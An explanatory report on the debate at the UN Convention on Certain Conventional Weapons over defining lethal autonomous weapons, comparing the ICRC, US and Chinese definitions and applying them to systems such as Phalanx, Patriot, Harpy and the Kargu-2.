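# Defining lethal autonomous weapons: the debate at the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

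## The Geneva talks and the choice of a characterization over a definition

Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are, roughly, weapons that, once a person has activated them, can find and attack targets without human intervention. The idea is older than the current interest in artificial intelligence. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles closing on a warship, entered service in 1980 and searches, tracks and fires without operator input during an engagement. Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that militaries have so far used such weapons mainly against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians, and expects machine learning to extend them to more kinds of targets and surroundings. Since 2014 states have met in Geneva to discuss whether these weapons need new international rules, and for most of that time they have disagreed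 about which weapons they were discussing.

### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. The treaty is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how wars are fought and includes the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters. It consists of a short framework convention and separate protocols, which states add when they agree on rules for a particular type of weapon, such as land mines or blinding lasers. In its primer *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) considered this structure well suited to new developments in weapons. Many states would like the talks on LAWS to end in a new protocol.

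The convention had 128 parties in November 2026 (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). They decide by consensus, so any party can block a text by objecting. This veto applies to reports, mandates and procedure as well as the final treaty text. In November 2024 Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure for the annual meeting only if the other parties restricted the participation of observers, so the parties met informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). In an earlier dispute over incendiary weapons, Ireland complained that consensus had given "the power of veto to a small number of states" (Human Rights Watch, 2021, *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament*).

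The UN General Assembly, with 193 members, can adopt decisions by a two-thirds majority, and researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe growing pressure to take the issue there. They also give two reasons for keeping it in the CCW. The CCW is one of the few forums where the major powers still discuss arms control, and rules on autonomous weapons would achieve little without the militaries most likely to build them. China made the same point in 2017, when it warned that a treaty negotiated elsewhere without the "major players" would be "meaningless". Because the CCW works by consensus, a definition has to be acceptable both to the states that want a ban and to those with the most weapons to lose from one.

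### From informal meetings to the Group of Governmental Experts

The subject reached the CCW in 2013, after Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a moratorium on what he termed "lethal autonomous robots". The *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*, kept by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists three informal meetings of experts that followed, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. They were for discussion, and the chair of the 2016 meeting reported in a personal capacity, but the experts could also agree recommendations by consensus, according to UNODA. Roele (2016) reported in *From killer robots to incendiary weapons* that a formal body had widespread support by September 2016. That December, the convention's Fifth Review Conference established the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group, which is open to all parties, held its first, five-day meeting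 in November 2017.

The group's task has moved away from defining LAWS. In 2016 the parties noted that the group should consider "identification of characteristics and elaboration of a working definition of LAWS". The group's 2019 report concluded, more modestly, that a common understanding of concepts and characteristics could aid further work, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By 2020 the relevant agenda item was titled "Characterization of the systems under consideration". The mandate that the parties gave the group in 2023, which ran until 2026, does not mention a definition. Under the text reproduced by UNODA, the group was to agree by consensus on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the instrument could be a treaty or something weaker. From 2024 the Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, collected provisional wording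 for these elements in successive drafts known as the rolling text.

### Identify, select, engage

Most proposed descriptions of LAWS are based on who or what performs each step of an attack. Suppose a commander wants to stop a column of enemy tanks crossing a valley and has a missile that can recognize tanks.

To *identify* is to recognize something as a possible target. A soldier can do this by concluding from a video feed that the shape behind the trees is an enemy tank. A missile can do it by comparing what its sensors detect, such as heat or an outline, with a stored description.

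US Department of Defense policy, as UNIDIR reports it, defines *selecting* as deciding which particular target or group of targets the weapon will attack. A soldier might pick the lead tank and ignore the others. A missile selecting its own target might attack whichever tank best matches its stored description.

To *engage* is to use force. The soldier fires, or the missile turns and dives.

Under the US policy, a weapon may find and track possible targets, rank them, time the shot and steer itself to impact, and still count as "semi-autonomous" if a person has decided which targets to attack. In a statement to the GGE, *Characterization of the systems under consideration* (2020), the United States illustrated the distinction with much the same missile used in two ways. The weapon is semi-autonomous if the operator identifies one particular tank and fires at it. The US military classifies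 it as autonomous when the operator sends it to loiter over an area and it picks out and attacks tanks on its own.

In the loitering case the operator has still set the target parameters in advance. These are the features, such as a radar signal or a shape, that the weapon matches against what it senses. The operator may have specified a type of tank, an area and a time limit, but nobody has looked at an individual tank and decided to destroy it. Which vehicle gets hit depends on what drives through the valley, and if a tractor fits the profile, no person will have seen it before the missile strikes.

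Sari points out that there is no authoritative answer to whether setting parameters amounts to selecting a target, because "target selection" can cover both the operator's choice of a category and the machine's discovery of a particular member of it. UNIDIR had noted in 2017 that the answer affects how many weapons count as autonomous. If filling a target library counts as selection, a person has always selected the target and almost no weapon selects its own. If selection happens at the time of attack, when the system chooses among the objects it encounters, many more weapons are autonomous. UNIDIR also saw that commanders could abuse the ambiguity by designating a whole area, or a class as broad as "vehicles", as the target, and so keeping a weapon nominally semi-autonomous.

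The December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) does not exclude a system merely because a human operator sets the parameters of its targets, so it covers the loitering missile. It is less clear whether it covers the same missile fired at one chosen tank, because the draft applies to a system that "can" identify, select and engage without intervention, and the missile has that ability however the operator uses it. During the group's 2026 discussions, one delegation argued that the essential question is who determines the specific target, according to a United Nations transcript.

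The distinction also matters legally, because IHL requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. An operator who has picked a particular tank can do this before launch, but one who has only described a type of tank cannot, because the vehicle has yet to appear. Sari therefore concludes that part of the duty remains to be fulfilled after activation, whereas the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) suggests that the operator must fulfil all of it beforehand. Sari would also shift the definitional debate from the exact verbs to the division of labour between operator and machine, since people contribute to identification and selection even in a genuinely autonomous system.

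### What a definition does in a weapons treaty

A treaty's definition determines which weapons its prohibitions and duties cover. The GGE on LAWS draft, for example, includes measures to limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks that LAWS can carry out autonomously, and to make sure that people can deactivate them in time. These measures apply only to "LAWS", so none of them covers a weapon outside the draft's description.

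A state can therefore reduce its obligations by narrowing the definition. The working definition that the Netherlands submitted in 2017 covered only weapons whose attack humans cannot stop once it is launched. UNIDIR observed that this might leave very few systems, such as swarms or submersibles without communications. Adding an abort command would take a weapon out of the category, even if nobody ever used the command and the weapon chose every target itself. China's five-feature definition also requires that the weapon be impossible to terminate, while the ICRC's functional definition covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. UNIDIR describes similar bargaining in earlier CCW negotiations, where states split a category into "good" and "bad" weapons using technical criteria that the weapons' users and possessors had devised.

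A state gains only so much from a narrow definition, because IHL applies to every weapon and an indiscriminate attack is unlawful whatever the weapon is called. A narrow definition exempts weapons only from what a new instrument would add to existing law, so it matters more when the new rules are stricter. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC proposed banning LAWS designed or used to target people, and allowing the rest to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. If states accepted that proposal, the definition would determine whether an army may use a given weapon against soldiers at all.

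### The argument over a description without legal scope

A characterization is a working description of the weapons under discussion that leaves the legal scope of any future instrument open. Under the December 2025 draft, a lethal autonomous weapon system "can be characterized as" a combination of weapons and technology that performs the three steps without intervention by a human operator. This description does not rule out later changes or "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

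At the GGE's first session, however, Argentina called for a precise and unequivocal definition, and together with Mexico it urged one that could lead towards a prohibition. Acheson (2017) also reports in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* that Israel thought it "too early" to define the weapons, while the United Kingdom thought it "too early" to ban weapons that nobody had yet defined. Because the forum works by consensus, these two positions together could block any progress.

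The United States objected to the purpose that Argentina and Mexico had in mind. In its 2020 statement, it argued that states should identify characteristics in order to understand one another, not "with a view towards advancing a particular policy objective, like a ban". Its reasons were that delegations were using the same term for different things, engineers were still developing the technology, and some fears about unpredictable weapons might really concern the way people use them. These are fair points, but the United States was not neutral, since it had opposed a ban in 2017. Keeping policy out of the description also suited states that wanted no new rules.

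UNIDIR had expected both proponents and opponents to seek a definition that served their interests. To contain this problem, it suggested first describing the whole category broadly, then identifying the troubling applications within it, and only then deciding what to do about them. It thought some states resisted a broad description because they feared it would cast doubt on the legality of weapons they already owned. A characterization partly addresses that fear, because a weapon can fit it without being unlawful. The same reasoning underlies the "two-tier" approach in a working paper by a group of states, published by UNODA (2025), which would prohibit some LAWS and restrict the design and use of others.

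Other delegations held that a working description was enough to start on rules. In 2017, Switzerland supported a working definition but thought it unwise to settle yet on the kind of definition a legal instrument needs. Egypt went further, pointing out that states had prohibited blinding laser weapons without first defining them. That precedent is limited, though, because blinding lasers are a specific kind of device with a specific effect, whereas engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon. A definition of autonomous weapons therefore involves many more decisions about what to leave out.

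The main difficulty with a characterization is that it binds nobody, so governments can easily accept it. A government can agree to broad wording now and ask for its own missile defences to be exempt once treaty negotiations begin. The consensus rule will still let it block a treaty without that exemption. The Group of Governmental Experts may therefore have only postponed the dispute over scope.

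Supporters of negotiations reply that the postponement is reasonable because a state cannot judge whether it needs an exemption until it knows which rule it would be exempt from. The operator of an air-defence gun may accept duties to test the weapon and train its crew but would strongly object to a ban. In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details* (2025). The ICRC called the characterization in the group's draft report of July 2026 "a workable and principled definition" and considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a binding instrument, though it still wanted to add prohibitions. Its choice of the word "definition" suggests that those who want a treaty now see little difference between a characterization and a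 definition.

The reply depends on negotiations starting. The GGE adopted its final report, including the characterization, by consensus in September 2026, as a United Nations (2026) transcript confirms. At the Review Conference that November, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Ziegler reports that the parties still could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate one. By then it was much harder to argue that rules had to wait until states knew which weapons they were discussing. The missing definition was probably never the main obstacle for at least some governments.

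## The functional definition and China's five-feature definition

Two definitions have shaped much of the debate over which weapons count as autonomous. The ICRC defines autonomous weapons by what they do after a person activates them, so its definition includes some weapons that armies have used for decades. China's definition lists five properties, and few commanders would want a weapon with all of them.

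### The ICRC's functional definition

In its May 2021 position, the ICRC defined autonomous weapon systems as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) keeps this definition almost unchanged and explains its terms.

"Without human intervention" refers only to what happens after a person has switched on or launched the weapon. From then on, something in the surroundings triggers the strike. The weapon's sensors measure heat, movement, shape, weight, sound or radio signals, and it strikes if the readings match a general "target profile", the ICRC's term for a set of target parameters. The ICRC counts a weapon as autonomous even if a person is watching and can cancel the attack, and it notes that almost all autonomous weapons now in use are supervised in this way.

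"Apply force" covers more than killing. According to Sari, the ICRC explained in 2015 that "attack" meant using force against, neutralizing, damaging or destroying a target. A weapon that only shoots down missiles therefore fits the definition, which does not require lethality even though the GGE's mandate includes the word "lethal".

The user therefore "does not choose, or even know" the specific target, or exactly when and where the weapon will strike. The operator of the missile loitering over the valley, for instance, knows roughly where it will attack, but not when, or whether an ambulance will be passing the tank at that moment. The ICRC concludes that commanders must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, over the whole area and period, allowing for foreseeable changes after launch. They can do this only if few outcomes are possible, so the ICRC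 wants strict limits on targets, area and duration.

A system can meet the definition whether it is crude or complex, and whether or not it uses artificial intelligence. The ICRC includes mines, which it calls unsophisticated autonomous weapons. The definition excludes weapons whose autonomy is confined to other functions, such as navigation or locking on to a target that a person has already defined, and software that only advises commanders.

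The definition is broad, but the ICRC does not propose banning everything it covers. It would prohibit weapons that target people and weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The rest would remain lawful, subject to restrictions.

### The American definition

The United States, which opposed a ban, uses nearly the same words. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition expressly includes weapons that let an operator override them. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive dropped "human" from the 2012 version's "human operator", but the change makes little difference because the directive defines an operator as a person.

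The ICRC has no counterpart to the directive's semi-autonomous category, which covers weapons "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group but a model of tank does not, so an operator cannot select a target under the directive by naming a whole class of vehicles.

A weakness of the directive's definitions is that one missile can fit both. An autonomous weapon can select targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one that its users intend to employ in a certain way. The directive classes homing missiles that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the sensor's view. A weapon intended only for semi-autonomous use does not need the senior review that the directive requires for many autonomous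 ones. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that the US military fields some weapons capable of full autonomy as semi-autonomous by policy alone. A change of policy could turn them into autonomous weapons without changing the hardware.

The American definition may change. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS wants the definition to cover the software that links sensors, decisions and weapons, treating the whole chain as a weapon system, which would make it much broader than the ICRC's definition.

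### Two meanings of "select"

Both definitions rely on the word "select", which Sari shows has a broad and a narrow meaning in the GGE's debates. In the broad sense, selecting a target includes finding out what an object is. The ICRC used the word this way in 2015, when it explained "select" as searching for or detecting, identifying and tracking a target. In the narrow sense, selecting is only the decision to attack one object rather than another, once a person or machine has established what they are. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, uses the verb narrowly. It requires commanders who can choose between several military objectives for a similar advantage to select the one whose attack is expected to endanger civilians least.

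The US directive does not settle the matter, because it defines target selection as "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement", and the meaning of "identification" is also disputed. The ICRC has changed how it divides the steps. In 2014 it listed acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking separately. A year later it treated acquiring and tracking as part of selection, and in 2025 it proposed that the GGE name identification separately again.

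Whether some weapons meet the functional definition depends on what "select" means. Sari argues that a mine does not select, because it reacts to whatever sets it off without comparing it to anything, but that a weapon that searches an area and tests each object against a profile does, even if the first match is the only one. The ICRC includes both, because it requires only that a sensor trigger the force on the basis of a general profile.

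Some delegations have pointed out that the narrow meaning also creates a loophole. If selection is just the final approval, an operator who clicks "yes" to every target the machine proposes has selected those targets. The weapon then falls outside any definition that requires it to select targets itself, even if the operator gave each click little thought. Sari would close the loophole by reading "select" broadly and dropping "identify" as a separate condition.

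"Identify" has even more meanings. Sari counts five in the GGE's discussions, and the missile searching a valley for tanks illustrates them all. The missile may identify a tank by detecting an object that stands out from the background, by matching that object to its stored profile of a tank, or by confirming that it is the particular tank the crew chose. People identify tanks before launch when they build the profile. Lawyers use the word to mean judging that an object is a military objective and therefore open to attack. A delegate who wants to keep "identify" in the text because it supports the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters has this legal meaning in mind. An engineer reading the same text would probably think of the stored profile.

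### China's position from 2016 to 2026

In its *Position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016), China said that states had to settle the definition and scope of LAWS before discussing anything else. It rejected "meaningful human control", a term that treaty supporters favour, as too vague to replace a strict definition of the human role. It also doubted that LAWS could tell soldiers from civilians, held that they could not make proportionate decisions, and supported a binding protocol on their use like the one on blinding lasers. Those doubts apply to almost any weapon that finds its own targets near civilians.

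China's definition two years later covered far fewer weapons. Its April 2018 paper to the GGE characterized LAWS by lethality, autonomy, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate effect and evolution. The legal-affairs site Lawfare described this list at the time as very narrow. On 13 April the Chinese delegation said it wanted a protocol banning fully autonomous lethal weapons. It told the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) that the ban would cover use but not development or production.

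China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeats the five features in almost the same wording, but uses them to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which China would prohibit. China stresses that this classification "will not hamper further discussions of the definition of LAWS". The wider definition has been open since then, though China hinted at it by proposing to concentrate on autonomous platforms with a lethal payload. It also saw no humanitarian concern where a weapon's autonomy plays no part in the "killing chain", as with reconnaissance drones. This is close to the position of the ICRC, which also disregards autonomy outside the attack itself.

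In the 2022 paper, "acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous but are always under human control, comply with IHL, and can be suspended by people at any time. Some weapons fit neither category. For example, a weapon that attacks only radars and never learns, but that nobody can recall after launch, has too few of the five features to be unacceptable, yet it is not acceptable because nobody can suspend it. China does not explain how to treat such weapons, which are among those that most need a rule.

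China's later statements have not filled the gap. Its *Working paper* (2025), dated that November, supported the GGE's work without mentioning the definition or the five features. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako found the five-part threshold unchanged in China's contributions through the 2025 sessions, and no new working papers by early 2026. In October 2025 China told a General Assembly committee that it would support negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". Those conditions included prior agreement on working characterizations and scope. The next month it abstained on a resolution on LAWS that 156 states backed. China did not block the GGE's characterization in September 2026, but that characterization only describes the field and does not commit China to a wider ban.

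### Requiring all five features at once

China would prohibit weapons with "all of the five characteristics", so each feature is another condition a weapon must meet before the ban applies. China also says that the list is not exhaustive, and any addition could narrow the ban further.

*Lethality* means that the weapon has a sufficient lethal charge and the means to use it. This condition excludes few weapons, since a missile that can wreck a radar can usually kill the radar's crew.

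In China's definition, *autonomy* means that no person intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task. The ICRC's definition concerns only the selection of targets and the use of force. If an operator corrects a weapon's route halfway, the weapon may still choose and strike its target alone, so it could meet the ICRC's definition but not China's.

*Impossibility of termination* means that nobody can stop the operation once it has started. As with the Dutch wording of 2017, a weapon with an off switch does not meet this condition, even if the enemy can jam the abort signal or the operator has only two seconds to send it. The American definition avoids this problem by counting weapons with an override as autonomous.

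*Indiscriminate killing* means that the weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets. IHL already prohibits such a weapon, because its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective. A new ban could go further by forbidding states to develop or produce the weapon, but in 2018 China wanted the ban to exclude development and production. The condition is also hard to reconcile with a weapon that selects its targets. A weapon that attacks only what matches the profile of a tank does not attack regardless of target, even if it often mistakes tractors for tanks. Most of the weapons in the ICRC's definition would not meet this condition, because they are designed to select targets.

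*Evolution* means that the weapon learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expected. Software that stays fixed after launch cannot do this. China conceded in 2022 that both autonomy and evolution need more specific criteria. The ICRC also worries about weapons that keep learning after activation, because their users may not be able to predict or limit the effects. It considers that unpredictability enough reason for a ban, whether or not the weapon has an off switch.

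A weapon that lacks any one of the five features falls outside the ban. A state could therefore avoid the ban by including an abort command or using software that does not learn in use, and most armies would want both anyway. If any single feature were enough, the ban would absurdly cover ordinary rifles, because they are lethal. A workable compromise might require lethality, autonomy and at least one of the other three features. China has not proposed this change, which would extend the ban from a nearly hypothetical weapon to some that exist.

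### Self-interest or a ban on the worst weapons

Critics think China's definition is deliberately narrow. Mako argues in the Lieber Institute article that the cumulative test excludes a wide range of emerging weapons, many of which China is developing, and lets China advocate humanitarian principles at little risk. CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) noted that the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day that China's delegation in Geneva called for the ban it proposed.

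The coincidence proves less than it seems to, because a ban on use alone does not forbid a development contest, and a swarm that people can recall would not meet the five conditions. But it does show that the proposal would not have restricted China's programme. It is harder to establish whether China chose the wording for that reason, and other military powers have also preferred definitions that exclude their own weapons.

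China defends a limited ban by arguing that autonomy in one part of an attack does not make the attack indiscriminate, so a general prohibition could take away legitimate means of defence. Chinese delegates have told researchers that they do not consider the five features narrow, because they expect technically advanced countries, especially the United States, to be able to build weapons with no human oversight soon. The protocol on blinding lasers offers some support for this approach, because states agreed on it before armies had used such weapons widely, and consensus is easier to reach on banning a weapon that no state yet depends on.

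This is a reasonable case for a narrow ban, provided that something else governs the remaining weapons. The ICRC's proposal also prohibits some weapons and restricts others. But the ICRC wants the restrictions in a binding treaty, whereas China's 2022 paper would have countries decide on "their own specific measures". China's ban would cover almost no weapons and leave the rest to national discretion, so the critics are right that it would change little in practice, whatever China's motive.

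### Other "full autonomy" definitions

France, Russia and the United Kingdom have also at times reserved the term for very advanced machines, though without all of China's conditions. In 2016 France described LAWS as weapons with no human supervision, meaning no communication or control link to the military chain of command. In 2022 France, Germany and other European states proposed to outlaw weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other weapons with autonomous features. Like China that year, France now treated full autonomy as a criterion for a ban rather than as part of the definition, but it did not also require that a banned weapon be indiscriminate or able to evolve.

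The Russian Federation (2018), in its paper to the GGE, took as a premise that existing military systems with a high degree of automation or autonomy should not count as LAWS. Russia wanted to protect these weapons, but excluding them is a poor way to define the category, because two weapons that work identically would differ in status depending on when they entered service.

In 2018 the United Kingdom treated a weapon as autonomous only if it could reason. According to Sari, it told the GGE that systems like the Phalanx gun can detect a target using parameters that a controller has specified, but cannot both detect and select one "based on their own reasoning". On that view, a weapon that only matches signals to a profile is never autonomous, however little people are involved in the attack. The British position has since moved much closer to the functional definition. In 2023 the United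 Kingdom joined the United States, Australia, Japan and others in submitting draft articles on weapons that can "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" without further human input after activation.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard compared the official definitions of states and of bodies such as NATO and the ICRC in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). They found that the definitions emphasize different aspects of the weapons and so lead to different views of the legal and ethical problems, which makes agreement on rules harder. They identified four aspects as essential: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control and the purpose of use. Under the definition they proposed, an autonomous weapon must be able to pursue its goal and identify, select or attack a target without another agent's intervention. It may or may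 not be able to change its own rules, and it may operate with or without human control. Two of China's five conditions, evolution and the impossibility of termination, are therefore optional under this definition.

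## Whether missile defences, loitering munitions and other existing weapons count

Armed forces have long used weapons that attack targets no person has individually chosen. If a new instrument covered those weapons, the states that own them might have to restrict their use or even give some up. Six examples show which weapons the ICRC, American and Chinese definitions cover, and which cases are doubtful.

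### How the six weapons work

The Phalanx gun protects a single ship. Sari describes how, in automatic mode, it searches for targets, tracks them, evaluates threats, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, all on its own. The crew can override the gun but does not approve individual shots. More than twenty navies besides the US Navy have adopted it.

A Patriot battery defends a large area on land by firing missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. Its radar and computers find and track the targets. Depending on how the battery is set up, a person may have to approve each launch or may only be able to stop one.

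The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles an area until it finds a target to dive into. Its crew programs a search area without needing to know where any enemy radar is, and the Harpy can spend about two and a half hours there scanning for radar signals. It compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives at a match without human confirmation. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy automatically breaks off the attack.

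An anti-vehicle mine explodes when a vehicle touches it or comes close. The soldiers who lay it choose the place and the type of fuse, but not which vehicle sets it off. A fuse that responds to the weight of a military truck may also respond to the weight of a loaded bus.

A fire-and-forget missile steers itself after launch to a target that a person has picked, such as a particular tank. Some types lock on to the target only in flight.

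In the last example, a pilot flies an armed drone by remote control while AI software recommends targets. Israel's Habsora system reportedly makes such recommendations by cross-referencing telephone data, images and locations. The software applies no force, and a person decides whether to fire.

### How the three definitions apply

| Weapon | Who or what settles on the individual target | ICRC | United States | China's five features |
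|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | The gun's radar and computer | Yes | Yes, as an operator-supervised weapon | No: the crew can stop it |
| Patriot battery | The crew or the computer, depending on the mode | Yes, if it fires without approval | Yes | No: the crew can stop it |
| Harpy | The munition, by matching radar signals | Yes | Yes | No: it attacks only matching radars and does not learn |
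| Anti-vehicle mine | Whichever vehicle sets it off | Yes | Directive does not apply to mines | No, but mainly because it cannot learn |
| Fire-and-forget missile at a chosen target | The person who fires it | No | No: semi-autonomous | No |
| Piloted drone with AI targeting advice | The pilot, on the software's recommendation | No | No | No |

None of the six weapons meets all of China's conditions. The mine, the crudest of the six, comes closest. It is lethal, it works without human involvement, simple models have no off switch, and it does not distinguish between a tank and a bus. It falls outside China's ban because it cannot learn. The Harpy is much more capable but further from the definition, since it attacks only signals in its library.

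The United States excludes mines as a matter of policy more than logic. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists mines among the weapons to which the Pentagon's directive does not apply. Yet the Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS* cites the Pentagon's law-of-war manual for the view that mines are rudimentary autonomous weapons. A practical reason to leave mines out of the Geneva talks is that the CCW already has a protocol on them, which the GGE has treated as adequate.

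Whether the Patriot missile defence system counts as autonomous can depend on whether a definition is based on what a weapon can do or how it is used. Under the ICRC's definition, a Patriot battery is not autonomous while its crew must approve each launch, because a person intervenes before the battery applies force. The American definition depends on whether the weapon "can" select and engage targets, so it covers a battery with an automatic mode even when that mode is off. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States named Patriot, Phalanx and the naval Aegis system as examples of defensive autonomous weapons.

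A fire-and-forget missile stays outside the definitions only if a person's choice determines what it hits. An anti-radiation missile and a Harpy both home in on radar signals. Pilots fire the missile at a radar they have already found, and it has little time to find anything else, whereas the Harpy searches for radars nobody has located. Sari notes that the missile becomes much like the Harpy if the crew lets its seeker accept any radar in a wide area.

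A software update could bring a weapon within the definition after a state has bought it. The Israeli SPICE-250 guided bomb recognizes targets by comparing camera images with characteristics it has learned. Normally the pilot assigns a particular target to each bomb. Its manufacturer has said that the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether the bomb may attack something else if it cannot find that target, and that a later upgrade might let it select a second target automatically.

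The United States has not been consistent about such missiles either. Its directive can class missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous, which spares them extra review. But the 2024 submission lists them with Aegis and Patriot as weapons that "can select and engage targets" and have long been used without legal controversy. Including them in that list helps the American argument that autonomous weapons are not new.

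### AI targeting advice

The drone with AI advice is outside all three definitions because a person decides whether to fire. SIPRI researchers reached the same conclusion about the GGE's draft characterization. An earlier version from August 2024 also covered systems that "support the accomplishment of these tasks", but the Chair dropped those words that November. At the group's last session in 2026, Australia said it understood that the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems that provide information to LAWS.

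Some participants nevertheless argue that the software falls within the group's mandate because it raises similar legal and humanitarian concerns. The same loophole exists here, since an operator can click "yes" to every target, and the United States concedes that someone who only reflexively presses a button to approve strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment".

SIPRI's researchers warn that including decision-support software could reopen the characterization and force the group to start over. Besides this practical reason for leaving the software out, there is a substantive one, which is that it raises a different question. A weapon that finds its own target raises the question of what its users must know before launch, whereas software that advises a drone pilot raises the question of whether the pilot's decision is good enough. Rules on training, time and access to evidence could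 address that second question without classifying the drone as autonomous, but leaving the software out will not by itself produce such rules.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, is the weapon that news reports most often describe as the first autonomous weapon used in battle. A UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that such munitions had hunted down retreating forces in Libya the year before. The panel said the Kargu-2 had a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

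The panel's report is evidence that the munitions were used, but it does not establish that they chose their own targets. "Fire, forget and find" describes what a weapon can do, and an operator could have chosen the targets even if the munitions "remotely engaged" the fighters, as the panel states. The head of STM, which makes the Kargu-2, says that the weapon's autonomy is mainly for navigation and that it cannot select a target and attack unless an operator presses a button, but this is only the manufacturer's claim. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, consider it difficult to verify whether the munition operated fully autonomously in the reported strikes.

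If the manufacturer is right, the Kargu-2 is remotely operated and none of the three definitions covers it. If it can find and attack targets alone, the American definition covers it regardless of how it was used in Libya, while the ICRC's would cover the Libyan strikes only if no operator chose the targets. Some analysts have argued that armies have used LAWS in the war in Ukraine, but US defence officials had not verified this by February 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

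### The case for leaving existing weapons out

The GGE's mandate refers to "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems". A gun that has been in service since 1980 is not an emerging technology in the ordinary sense. Acheson reports that at the group's first session, in November 2017, France and Italy argued that autonomous weapons were solely a future technology. Egypt disagreed and said that existing technology or systems could also be included.

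That disagreement also affected which weapons a ban might cover. Egypt wanted to prohibit the development, production and use of autonomous weapons. If the category had included existing weapons and the ban had applied to all of them, navies could have lost the guns that protect their ships. France thought a ban was premature, and limiting the discussion to future weapons also kept existing arsenals out of it.

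The wording of the mandate cannot settle whether existing weapons count. It refers to emerging *technologies*, and a state can fit new recognition software to an old missile. Those who want to widen the debate to include decision-support software rely on the words "in the area of" in the same phrase.

The case for special treatment is stronger for defensive weapons, because they may have only seconds to react. The United States points out that a machine can hit incoming projectiles with far greater speed and accuracy than a human gunner. If a person had to choose each target, a missile could hit a ship before the ship's defences fired. In such cases less human involvement may save lives, including those of civilians when a battery is protecting a city.

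According to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Czechia asked the group at its final session in August 2026 to avoid interpretations that could "automatically encompass" defensive systems working under strict time constraints. Its examples were air and missile defences and the active protection systems that shield vehicles. Czechia wanted the group to consider what people and machines each do in a particular operation, as well as the system's design. It distinguished between people setting target parameters in advance and people determining a specific target or group of targets.

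That distinction may not give Czechia what it wants. The crew of a Phalanx sets parameters in advance and does not choose individual missiles, so the gun would still count as autonomous unless "whatever missiles attack this ship" qualified as a specific group of targets. A reading that loose could also cover "whatever hostile radars are in this area", in which case the Harpy would not count as autonomous either.

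Supporters of exclusion can also point out that these weapons mostly attack objects. An incoming missile has nobody on board, and a ship at sea usually has few civilians around it. US policy has reflected this distinction. An earlier version of the Department of Defense's directive allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but not to select people as targets. However, an exemption for every weapon aimed at objects would be too broad. It would include many offensive weapons, and attacks on objects can still kill people. Patriot can shoot down crewed aircraft, and a Harpy that hits a radar may kill the people operating it. An exemption limited to weapons that intercept uncrewed missiles and shells would be easier to justify.

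### The case for including them

A weapon's age does not change the legal problem. The crew of a Phalanx and the crew of a weapon built next year both have to decide whether it is safe to let the machine attack before they know the individual target. The Pentagon wrote its definition after surveying how American forces already used advanced weapons, and the United States says the definition is meant to describe systems like Aegis and Phalanx. It would be odd to adopt wording based on those systems and then exclude them.

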